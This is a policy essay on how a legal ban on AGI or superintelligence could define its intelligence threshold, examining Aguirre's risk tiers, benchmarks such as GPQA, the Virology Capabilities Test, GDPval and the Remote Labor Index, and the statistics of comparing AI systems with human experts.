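# Setting the Superhuman-Capability Threshold in AI Prohibitions

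## Bans defined by autonomy, generality and intelligence

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would forbid companies from building the most capable systems, either permanently or until someone can show that they are safe. These proposals usually target artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches humans across nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability. Such a ban needs a threshold, the level of ability at which it starts to apply, and developers, regulators and courts must all be able to tell whether a given system has reached it.

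Ability alone is a poor criterion for a ban because it would cover chess programs, which beat every human player but can do nothing else. Some drafters therefore limit a ban to systems that act independently, handle many kinds of task and perform them very well. The last of these conditions is the ban's intelligence axis.

Anthony Aguirre developed this approach in detail in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre is a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and, according to the essay's website, a co-founder and the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. He wrote the essay in his own name, not as the institute's official position. He urges governments to close the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence and to encourage "Tool AI" instead, meaning systems that people can keep under control.

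Aguirre expands AGI as "Autonomous General Intelligence" and treats it as the overlap of three properties. Autonomy is the ability to carry out many-step tasks without much human oversight. Generality is breadth, including tasks the system wasn't specifically trained for. Intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks. His examples of systems high on one property and low on the others are a bot that bids in auctions (autonomy), a small language model (generality), and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program (intelligence). He argues that only humans currently combine all three to a high degree, and that a machine that did so could replace people wholesale. He also warns that pushing hard on one property tends to raise the others. In a later paper, *Control Inversion*, he keeps the same three properties and singles out autonomy in a passage that Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 435*.

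### The tiers

Aguirre rates a system as strong or weak on each axis, and the number of strong axes sets its risk tier, from RT-0 to RT-3. RT-4 depends on computation, which he measures in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). The obligations are based mainly on safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system's risk stays below a set level. Nearly the same tiers had appeared a month earlier in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025).

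| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak on all three axes | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong on one axis | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong on two axes | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong on all three axes | Pre-approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, plus features such as a permanent kill switch |
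| RT-4 | Over 10^27 FLOP in training, or over 10^20 FLOP per second in running | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

A system that is strong on all three axes falls in RT-3, which is not a ban. Outright prohibition begins at RT-4, which sets computation caps that Aguirre would let governments adjust. His table applies RT-4 to any model that "also" exceeds the caps, which might suggest that a model must first be strong on every axis. But the Future of Life Institute's version lacks that word, and in his main text the caps cover any AI model, so the better reading is that exceeding the caps is enough for a model to be banned.

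Aguirre nonetheless describes the whole package as a way to maintain a prohibition on full AGI. This makes sense if nobody can supply the guarantee that RT-3 requires. The Future of Life Institute holds that nobody yet knows how to control AGI, and if that is right, pre-approval amounts to a ban until the science improves. Aguirre also wants strict liability for systems high on all three axes, which would make developers liable for harm even when they are not at fault. He hopes that companies will then choose not to build such systems.

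The caps are a backstop, and Aguirre concedes that a computation limit, unless quite low, is unlikely to stop an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society. He calls computation a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. Much therefore depends on whether a regulator rates a system's intelligence as "strong". Counting axes can also miss a danger. Aguirre adds in a note that an expert virology system, even a narrow and passive one, probably belongs in a higher tier than the count would give it.

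### Where the essay draws the intelligence line

Expert level here means the performance of a typical qualified practitioner in a domain, and top-human level means that of the best living practitioners. A superhuman system outperforms every human in the domain. Aguirre uses "superhuman" more loosely. He equates full AGI with "super-human general-purpose AI", although a system that only equalled the top experts would satisfy his definition of full AGI.

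Aguirre's essay contains several inconsistent versions of the intelligence condition. In the executive summary, full AGI has all three properties at levels "matching or exceeding top human capability". In the chapter that defines AGI, he requires the system to perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above top expert level, and to acquire new skills and carry them into new domains. He notes that no human meets this standard and that only a large collection of top experts would. A table in the same chapter omits the word "top" and puts full AGI "at or beyond expert level".

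Appendix D, which contains the tiers, sets a lower threshold. It classes a system as strong in intelligence if it matches human experts on the tasks it does best and, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks. In Appendix C, on liability, Aguirre exempts "weak" systems from strict liability, roughly meaning those that perform below human expert level at their intended tasks.

His three example systems show how much the wording matters. AlphaFold is DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. GPT-4 is a general language model that OpenAI released in 2023, and o3 is a later OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before answering. The table gives results for only the intelligence condition, one of the three that a system would have to meet.

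| Wording | AlphaFold | o3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or above top human capability (summary) | Meets it on its one task | Arguable: top-expert results in coding, weaker elsewhere | Falls short |
| Top expert level on essentially all cognitive tasks (definition of full AGI) | Falls short | Falls short | Falls short |
| Expert level on the tasks it does best (Appendix D) | Meets it | Meets it | Falls short |
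| At least expert level on its intended tasks (Appendix C) | Meets it | Depends on what the developer intended | Probably falls short |

Aguirre made the judgments under Appendix D himself, and he wrote in March 2025 that no existing system met the definition of full AGI. The other entries follow from his wording and the abilities he reports.

AlphaFold is easy to classify. It outperforms any human at its task, so it is strong in intelligence, but it is still in RT-1 because it is neither general nor autonomous. It falls short of the full-AGI definition only because that definition requires breadth. A drafter who copied the definition into a three-part ban would therefore test for generality twice.

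The inconsistency has practical consequences for o3. The Future of Life Institute rated o3 as both general and intelligent and placed it in Risk Tier 2, so only its weak autonomy kept it out of Risk Tier 3. If a company wrapped o3 in software that let it act on its own for long stretches, the result would be strong on all three axes under Appendix D, and the RT-3 row of the table calls such a system "AGI". Yet Aguirre's chapter on definitions rates o3 with tools as only "possibly" expert-competitive, at least in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences, and expert-competitive is a full grade below AGI. The two wordings could serve different purposes, with the stricter one defining what nobody should build and the looser one marking where close supervision starts. Aguirre does speak of managing expert-competitive systems "near the full AGI threshold". If so, the two levels need different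 names, and a statute would have to state which one triggers the ban.

GPT-4 does not meet the threshold under any of the wordings, although Aguirre reports that on its release it matched or exceeded typical human performance on university entrance tests and bar exams. A ban with its threshold set at typical human performance on those tests would have covered GPT-4.

The exemption in Appendix C is easier to qualify for on this axis when a model's stated purpose is broader, which is almost certainly not what Aguirre wants. A firm that offers o3 as an assistant for every kind of work could argue that the model is weak because it trails experts at many tasks, but a firm that offers it only for programming could not.

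### Why "human level" is hard to pin down

Aguirre doubts that "human level" is well defined, for two reasons. First, people differ enormously in how well they do any given kind of cognitive work, so there is no single level to match. Second, ability has many dimensions, which correlate imperfectly in people and may correlate quite differently in machines. Even if a human level were fixed for each ability, an AI system would be far above some of these levels and well below others. He gives the example of the systems of early 2025, which far exceeded people in rapid arithmetic and memory but trailed them in abstract reasoning and creative problem-solving.

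A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a human baseline is the measured performance of a defined group of people on the same tasks. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of PhD-level science questions, Aguirre cites scores of 56% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 78% for its successor o1 and 88% for o3, against a human baseline of 70%, the average for experts. These scores put o3 above expert level on those questions, but they don't show whether it is above top-human level, because an average doesn't show how well the best experts did.

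The gap between expert level and top-human level can be large. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, places people and AI models on one scale built from technical and scientific benchmarks. The average human scores 0.55, a domain expert 2.54, a committee of domain experts 2.97 and a top performer, such as a Fields Medal mathematician, 4.53. The gap between expert and top performer is as large as the gap between average human and expert. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the domain expert, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored below both the committee and the top performer. On this scale, an expert-level threshold would have covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, while a top-human threshold would not have covered GPT-5. The scale covers only closed-ended test questions, which the experts answered under limited time, and the General-Purpose AI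 Policy Lab warns that an expert-level score does not mean a model can replace experts at work.

The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* goes somewhat further than Aguirre in treating ability as having many dimensions. It rejects the idea that AI progresses in a line from narrow skill to human-level general intelligence and then to superintelligence. Instead, it predicts a mix of superhuman and subhuman performance, even within a single domain. If this is right, there may be no moment at which a system "reaches" human level, and a ban triggered by that moment could remain inactive while the system grows very powerful in some respects.

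A model's score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, extra computation and fine-tuning that testers use to draw out its best performance. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, includes state-of-the-art elicitation in a sample safety framework so that developers do not underestimate what their models can do. Aguirre allows for elicitation on the autonomy axis, where a system counts as strong if it "can easily be made to perform" many-step tasks, but he includes no such phrase for intelligence. Read literally, Appendix D leaves open whether GPT-4 with better tools and more computation is the same weak system or a different, stronger one.

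### What a drafter has to decide

Anyone who sets such a threshold has to fill the same gaps, including the people behind the Statement on Superintelligence and the bills in the US Congress. The first step is to specify what is being measured, because "competence at cognitive tasks" could refer to the accuracy of the answers, the difficulty of the problems, or the speed and cost of the work. Aguirre allows superintelligence to consist in greater "generality, quality, speed, and/or other measures", so it is unclear whether a system no better than a good chemist but a hundred times faster would count.

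Definitions also differ in which humans they compare AI with. Aguirre at various points uses the average human, the typical professional, the expert and the top expert, and for superintelligence the collective expertise of humanity. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult.

Reliability matters because a system may reach expert level on its good attempts and fail on many others. Aguirre gives the example of a task with 20 steps, all of which must go right. A worker who gets each step right 97% of the time completes the whole task only about half the time (0.97 to the power 20 is roughly 0.54). He notes that people do such tasks all the time. If a threshold omits the required success rate, a developer could cite a system's failures to argue that it falls below the threshold, and a regulator could dispute this by citing its successes.

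A drafter also needs an aggregation rule to combine results from many domains into one verdict. Aguirre's phrases range from the tasks a model does best, through "most tasks" and "a broad range of tasks", to "essentially all" of them. For a system with uneven abilities, the choice among these can matter more than whether the benchmark is experts or top experts. AlphaFold, for example, meets a threshold based on the tasks it does best but will never meet one that requires essentially all tasks.

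The last decision is what proof to require for an exemption. Under Appendix C, a developer must prepare a safety case and have it approved by a government agency or an auditor with credentials from one. Credible estimates of computation are enough to support a claim that a system uses little of it. If the developer instead claims that the system is weak, it must show that the model performs below expert level at its intended tasks. The evidence for that is a set of failures, and better elicitation might turn them into successes.

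## What the intelligence axis should measure

A regulator could measure what Aguirre calls "competence at cognitive tasks" in at least four ways. For a model that advises on virology, the regulator could count its correct answers on an exam. It could have a virologist judge a finished piece of the model's professional work, such as a plan for an experiment. It could look at what people achieve in a laboratory with the model's help. Or it could test how fast the model learns a technique that scientists invented after its training. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so the choice of measure affects which systems a ban covers.

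### Formal definitions of intelligence

Some researchers have tried to define intelligence without measuring it against humans. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter imagine an agent that takes actions in an environment and receives observations and rewards. Its intelligence is, roughly, its ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments.

The numerical measure of this is a weighted sum over every environment that a computer program could simulate. Each environment contributes the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied by a weight that is larger for simpler environments. The weight is 2 to the power of −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The weight is about one in a thousand when K is 10 and about one in a million when K is 20.

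A regulator couldn't calculate this number. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) says it is computable only "asymptotically", meaning that a calculation can keep getting closer to the true value without finishing. The paper also concedes that building a practical test from it is not straightforward.

The weights are also disputed. They rest on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that principle as a basis for defining intelligence. The objection matters for a ban because a virology laboratory takes a very long program to describe, so success there would add almost nothing to an agent's total, however dangerous that success might be.

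In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks. He objects to equating intelligence with skill itself, because a developer can produce skill at almost any task with enough data. His measure accounts for the system's priors (built-in knowledge), its experience (practice or data) and how far the tasks differ from anything it has met before. If two programs play chess equally well, but one needed a thousand practice games and the other ten million, Chollet would call the first more intelligent, other things being equal.

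If a ban measured only learning efficiency, a model that reached expert level in virology by brute force would score low, although it could do as much harm as a quick learner with the same skill. But a test of present skill alone could miss a fast learner that scores below the threshold and then picks up the missing skills in use. A regulator therefore has good reason to test both.

Chollet's definition has other limits. The commentary *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that Chollet's tests, the ARC-AGI benchmarks, consist of puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve from memory, so they may measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence. It adds that definitions based on performance can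 have the opposite problem and be so loose that existing systems trivially pass.

### Speed, copies and quality

A model's skill on a single task is a poor measure of how much work it can do. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three possible forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing system across many fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, somewhat as humans are smarter than other animals.

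The first two forms need not be better than an expert at any single step. For example, a system might do a chemist's work only at expert level, but a human chemist works eight hours a day.

| System | Calculation | Expert-hours per day | Equivalent number of chemists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy at 100 times human speed | 24 × 100 | 2,400 | 300 |
| 10,000 copies at human speed | 24 × 10,000 | 240,000 | 30,000 |
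| 10,000 copies at 100 times human speed | 24 × 100 × 10,000 | 24,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

In a single day, the one fast copy does more than a full-time chemist does in a year of about 2,000 hours.

These totals overstate what the system would achieve. If chemists spend a tenth of a project waiting for reactions to finish, thinking 100 times faster makes the whole project only about nine times faster. Extra copies help only if the work can be divided into parts. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among 10,000 of them is weaker evidence than agreement among 10,000 chemists. And many ordinary chemists working together may never have the idea that an exceptional one would.

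Still, some difficult work can be divided among many workers. Anthropic reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its new model formalised a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. According to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), roughly 1,000 agents, or copies of the model working on their own, did the work.

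Whether the fast chemist counts as superhuman depends on whether the comparison includes a deadline. A top human chemist would do better work given unlimited time, but no human chemist could deliver as much by tomorrow. A ban meant to stop AI from replacing people wholesale has to account for this volume of output, which a top-human threshold based on individual answers would miss.

But speed and number of copies fit poorly on the intelligence axis, because they depend on how a company runs a model. Anthropic, for example, sells a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that generates text up to 2.5 times as fast. If speed counted as intelligence, a customer could push the same model over the threshold by changing a setting. A limit on the computation used to run a system, like the one in Aguirre's top tier, would cover both better, since both use computation. The intelligence axis can then measure the quality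 of the work.

### Expert answers and novice results

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, has questions about laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Virologists developed and reviewed the questions. The leading AI models outscored expert virologists on the test, which covers a field where mistakes or misuse could be catastrophic.

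*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats the VCT as a measure of "risk-relevant virology knowledge" and not of the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish. Beam's developers used only the text questions, which excludes the 172 of 279 questions that require images.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when beginners use such models. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

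The participants worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI help (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three.

This result doesn't show that the models were useless, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Their pooled estimate is that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore seems likely, but a very large one does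 not, at least for beginners using the models of mid-2025.

Uplift is the improvement in what people achieve with AI help, compared with the same people without it. It can differ from the model's own expertise for several reasons:

- **Questions:** An expert writes a VCT question in precise technical language and includes the relevant facts, but a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often gave participants incorrect sequences and materials.
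- **Hands:** Laboratory work involves physical skills that text conveys badly. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.
- **Alternatives:** Uplift depends on what people could do anyway. A model with an expert's knowledge adds little if a search engine already supplies the facts that the user needs.

The two measures can also diverge in the other direction, since a mediocre tutor can help a beginner a great deal. Uplift would also change if the user were a trained virologist or had robots to do the physical work. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

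A threshold based on VCT scores would have covered the leading models of 2025 in this domain, while one that required a large uplift for novices probably would not have. Uplift is the better measure for a rule against helping amateurs make weapons. It is a poor choice for the intelligence axis because it depends heavily on the user, and a ban on systems that could replace experts concerns what a system can do without a user. Exam scores suit this axis better, but the trial is a reason not to treat them as proof of practical competence.

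### Finished professional work

A regulator could avoid some of the weaknesses of exam questions by judging complete pieces of work. Two benchmarks do this, with very different results. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, uses office tasks such as preparing a price quote or a report on an insurance claim. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses projects from freelancers, such as product animations and interior designs.

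The February 2026 scores in the table come from a comparison by two researchers, Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations | 240 projects in 23 categories |
| Origin | Professionals devised them from their own work | Mostly projects that freelancers had already completed |
| Typical output | Text and office documents | Designs, 3D models, video and audio |
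| Average time for a human | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What counts as success | Experts prefer the AI's work to a professional's or call it a tie | A reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to a professional's |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

The gap persists when the model is the same. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scores 71% on GDPval, according to Brand and Burnham, and 2.5% on the public leaderboard for Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. GPT-5.2 did more reasoning on GDPval, but that can hardly explain so large a difference. Most of the gap probably comes from the kind of work, because models handle text far better than video or 3D design. "Professional work" is therefore too vague for a statute, which would have to specify the professions and tasks.

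Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Hinchcliffe reports that in November Anthropic published 41.3% for Fable 5.2, against 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Part of the rise since launch is due to better testing conditions. Early agents had an hour per project and little of the relevant software, while the July tests allowed up to 24 hours and supplied more than 30 professional applications.

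Expert level on either benchmark is well below 100%. If two equally good professionals did the same project, each would match or beat the other at least half the time. A system at expert level should therefore score at least 50%. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% on GDPval is above that mark, and Fable 5.2 is not far below it on the Remote Labor Index.

Even so, passing both benchmarks would not show that a system could do a whole job. Each task comes with the necessary information, and the AI submits its work once, without discussing it with anyone. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out projects that require teamwork or contact with a client.

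Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, has tried to make its tests more like ordinary employment by giving models its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Kelly Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models scored 65% on average. In November, Kelly Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two ranked highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A ban that relied on that index could therefore treat a model as the most intelligent in existence even though it fell short of an ordinary Epoch employee.

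Judging finished work is also expensive. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, but it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9% when human judges had given it 6.3%. On GDPval, human experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, so a regulator would need several judges for each piece of work and a rule for settling disagreements.

### Where the axes overlap

Finished work is the most convincing evidence of competence, but it also depends on autonomy. An agent that takes on a Remote Labor Index project must plan the work, operate the software and check the result without human help. When it fails, the regulator can't easily tell whether it lacked skill or couldn't manage the project alone. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents' inability to check their own work and fix mistakes, which could reasonably count as a lack of either skill or autonomy.

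This matters because Aguirre's tiers count the axes separately. A general model that is weak in both autonomy and intelligence falls in RT-1. If its developer improves only its ability to keep track of a long project, and the regulator rates both axes with long projects, the model could become "strong" on both at once and jump to RT-3. Conversely, a model with outstanding knowledge that loses track of long projects would look weak on both axes, and a three-part ban would not cover it even if a small team could easily supply the missing organisation.

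The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that took humans longer, so these results don't fit well with a time horizon, which rates a system by the length of task it can complete. But even the shortest project requires the agent to work alone, so every score still depends on both skill and independence.

Speed complicates the autonomy axis too. GDPval tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and Patwardhan and colleagues report that grading a comparison took an expert over an hour. A system working at 100 times human speed would finish about 340 such tasks a day. Checking them all, at over an hour each, would occupy more than 40 experts full-time. A company that couldn't afford this would probably check less, and the system would become more autonomous in practice without any change to the model.

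Generality overlaps with intelligence in a similar way. A high average across GDPval's 44 occupations requires breadth as well as skill, so a narrow system such as AlphaFold would fail. A high score on Legg and Hutter's measure also requires breadth, because the measure adds up performance over all environments. Chollet's measure overlaps with generality too, because Aguirre counts the ability to handle tasks outside a system's training as generality.

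One possible remedy is to test competence one step at a time. Experts would divide a project into steps beforehand, and a person would give the model each step along with correct results for the earlier ones. Judges would then compare the model's work on each step with an expert's. A model that lacks only the ability to organise a project would do well on this test.

The method also helps separate the causes of failure. Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time at each step of a ten-step project. If it had to get every step right, with no chance to correct errors, it would complete the project only about 11% of the time (0.8 to the power 10). Accumulated errors alone would explain a result near 11%, whereas a result of 2% would suggest that the model also had trouble managing the work.

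However, supplying the steps removes the need to decide what to do, which is often the hardest intellectual part of a project. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval tasks when the instructions contained less context. A test that always provides a plan would overrate a model that can follow good plans but cannot make them, and could underrate one whose main strength is planning.

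A regulator could test planning separately. The model would propose a plan for experts to judge but would not carry it out. This would test intelligence while requiring very little autonomy. In the rest of the test, every model would have to receive the same steps, with no further help from the person supplying them. Otherwise, the score would partly reflect that person's ability.

The overlap with generality is easier to reduce. A regulator can measure competence separately in each domain and use the number of domains only to assess generality. AlphaFold's narrowness would then lower only its generality rating.

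## Which humans an AI system is compared with

A regulator who tests competence separately in each domain must still decide whose score a system has to beat. *A Definition of AGI* uses a well-educated adult as the standard, while Aguirre's summary uses the best living practitioners. Qualified practitioners are an option between the two.

An AI system can also be compared with teams of humans. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) defines superintelligence partly as outperforming "expert ensembles" in every family of tasks by a statistically significant margin.

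A team can be a lower bar than an individual. On the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's scale, a committee of domain experts scored far below a single top performer, so a statute would have to say who belongs to the team. Statistical significance is also a poor guide to the size of a lead. The Kardashev-style scale divides a system's average lead by the standard error of that lead, with 2 as a possible cutoff. The standard error shrinks as tasks are added. If the lead equals a tenth of the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences, the result is 0.5 over 25 tasks and 2 over 400. A regulator could therefore reclassify the same system as superhuman by adding tasks, unless the law also set a minimum size for the lead.

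### Google DeepMind's levels

"Levels of AGI", from Google DeepMind (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023, in *Position*), is the best-known attempt to grade AI against people. It rates systems separately for breadth and performance. The performance scale, with the paper's examples of narrow systems, is as follows:

| Level | Performance | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs |
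| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish |

At levels 2 to 4, the percentiles refer only to people who have the skill. The comparison group for writing English, for example, is adults who are literate and fluent in English. Morris and colleagues don't always follow this rule. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because it makes better pictures than most people can draw, even though most people are not illustrators.

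The labels used by Morris and colleagues could also mislead a drafter. "Expert level" usually means the level of a typical qualified practitioner, who is at the 50th percentile and so only "Competent" on their scale. A law that used the term "expert level" and cited their scale would set the threshold at the 90th percentile, which nine in ten practitioners would not reach.

Morris and colleagues now call level 4 of the framework "Exceptional", a change in name only. A follow-up from Google DeepMind, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes a different comparison group. It would be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues would place an AI system on the human distribution for each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition.

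The general adult population is a sensible comparison group for abilities that every adult uses, but it sets a very low bar for specialist work. In a country with 200 million adults, the top 1% is two million people. If fewer people than that practise virology, a system could know more virology than 99% of adults but less than any virologist. A percentile threshold in a statute is therefore undefined unless the statute names the comparison population.

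### Why a sample cannot show that a system beats everyone

No one can establish the "Superhuman" level by testing a sample of people, because the best member of a small group is usually far below the best in the world. If skill in a profession follows a normal distribution, the best of ten randomly chosen practitioners will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2.

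If a system's skill is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, about 0.62% of practitioners are better, or roughly 6,200 people in a profession of a million. The chance that a random panel of ten includes none of them is 0.9938 to the power 10, or about 94%. In that case, the developer could truthfully announce that the system had outperformed every expert tested.

| Size of panel | Average skill of its best member (standard deviations above the mean) | Chance that the system beats everyone on it | Share of the profession that could be better than a system that beats the whole panel |
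|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 94% | 26% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 54% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The last column gives the largest share of practitioners who could be better than the system, at 95% confidence, if it beat everyone on the panel. This limit holds whatever the shape of the distribution. If 26% of practitioners were better than the system, a random panel of ten would still include none of them about one time in 20 (0.74 to the power 10 is roughly 0.05). Even if the system beat everyone on a random panel of 1,000, about 3,000 people in a profession of a million could still be better than it.

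Real studies are weaker than this, because volunteers are not a random sample and test scores depend partly on luck. Burnell and colleagues consider requiring a system to match the best person in their sample, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They also warn that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability.

Regulators could also identify the best people directly. This works in chess and Go, where players compete constantly and are ranked. Virology and most other professions have no such ranking. A ban on systems "better than all humans" would be hard to apply there, because a developer could always argue that someone outside the sample would have outperformed the system. A regulator can estimate the 90th percentile of human performance much more easily. Estimating the 99th takes several hundred people, since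 a random sample of 300 contains on average only three from the top 1%.

### How researchers build human baselines

Most baselines come from far fewer people than that, and researchers build them in different ways. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests biology skills relevant to biosecurity, *TasteVal* (2026) tests judgment in designing and interpreting experiments, and *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests the ability to build AI agents.

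| | *ABC-Bench* | *TasteVal* | *AppSci-Bench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience | 24 researchers with directly related experience, at least two per task | Two per task, excluding the task's authors |
| Time | Up to five hours per task | Same limit as the AI, after 4–16 hours of paid reading | Soft limit of four hours |
| AI help | None | A coding model, but no help with designing or interpreting experiments | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 |
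| Human result used | Average | Best attempt at each task | Each attempt separately |

The last row matters as much as the choice of people. The better of two randomly chosen experts outperforms, on average, only two-thirds of the profession, so a "best human attempt" can be well below top-human level. The best attempts at different tasks can also come from different people, so a system may score below the baseline overall while outscoring every individual who contributed to it.

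ABC-Bench paid human participants $200 per completed task, or $40 an hour for someone who used the full five hours, which is unlikely to attract leading scientists. Paying by the task also rewards people for finishing early. Both effects would lower the human score and make an AI system look better than it is. Time limits have the same effect on any task that a careful expert would spend longer on.

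AI help can have the opposite effect by strengthening the human baseline. AppSci-Bench compared people who could use Claude Opus 4.8 with an agent built on the same model. The agent trailed the stronger human attempt on most tasks. That result shows roughly what a person can add to the model, but not how the model compares with an unaided person. To keep AI out of the human baseline, ABC-Bench's organisers checked screenshots of participants' work and compared their answers with AI-generated ones.

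Comparisons across benchmarks are harder still, because the human reference can come from very different groups of people. *VISTA* (2026) takes its human reference for one set of games from a single computer science graduate student, the less experienced of two. For another set of games, it uses the median of the players drawn from 106 people recruited online, and for a set of visual puzzles, the average of 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree. An AI system could be above the human reference on one of these and below it on another just because the people were different.

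A regulator could at least require developers to describe the people an AI system was compared with. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developers would state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers would also report any differences between the human test and the AI's, or explain why they had no human baseline. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports from three leading developers against the standard. It found that the reports were inconsistent in many of the details they gave and that all of them omitted a few recommended details.

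### GPQA, ARC-AGI-2 and the Mathematical Olympiad

These choices affect some widely quoted comparisons. GPQA, the source of the Diamond questions that Aguirre cites, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after adjusting for errors they identified in retrospect. Skilled non-experts got 34%, although they spent over half an hour per question on average and could use the web freely. Guessing would give 25%. A model that scores 70% is therefore above or below expert level depending on which expert figure a regulator adopts.

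Neither expert figure is the score of a person who took the whole test, because the experts answered questions in their own fields. If each science supplied a third of the questions, a physicist who got 65% in physics and 34% elsewhere would score about 44% overall. A model that scored 55% would outscore the physicist but not the panel of specialists. The usual GPQA comparison is therefore closer to "best team" than it appears, and breadth again affects what should be a measure of intelligence.

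GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Selecting questions this way inflates the reviewers' score on the subset, so a fair baseline has to come from other experts.

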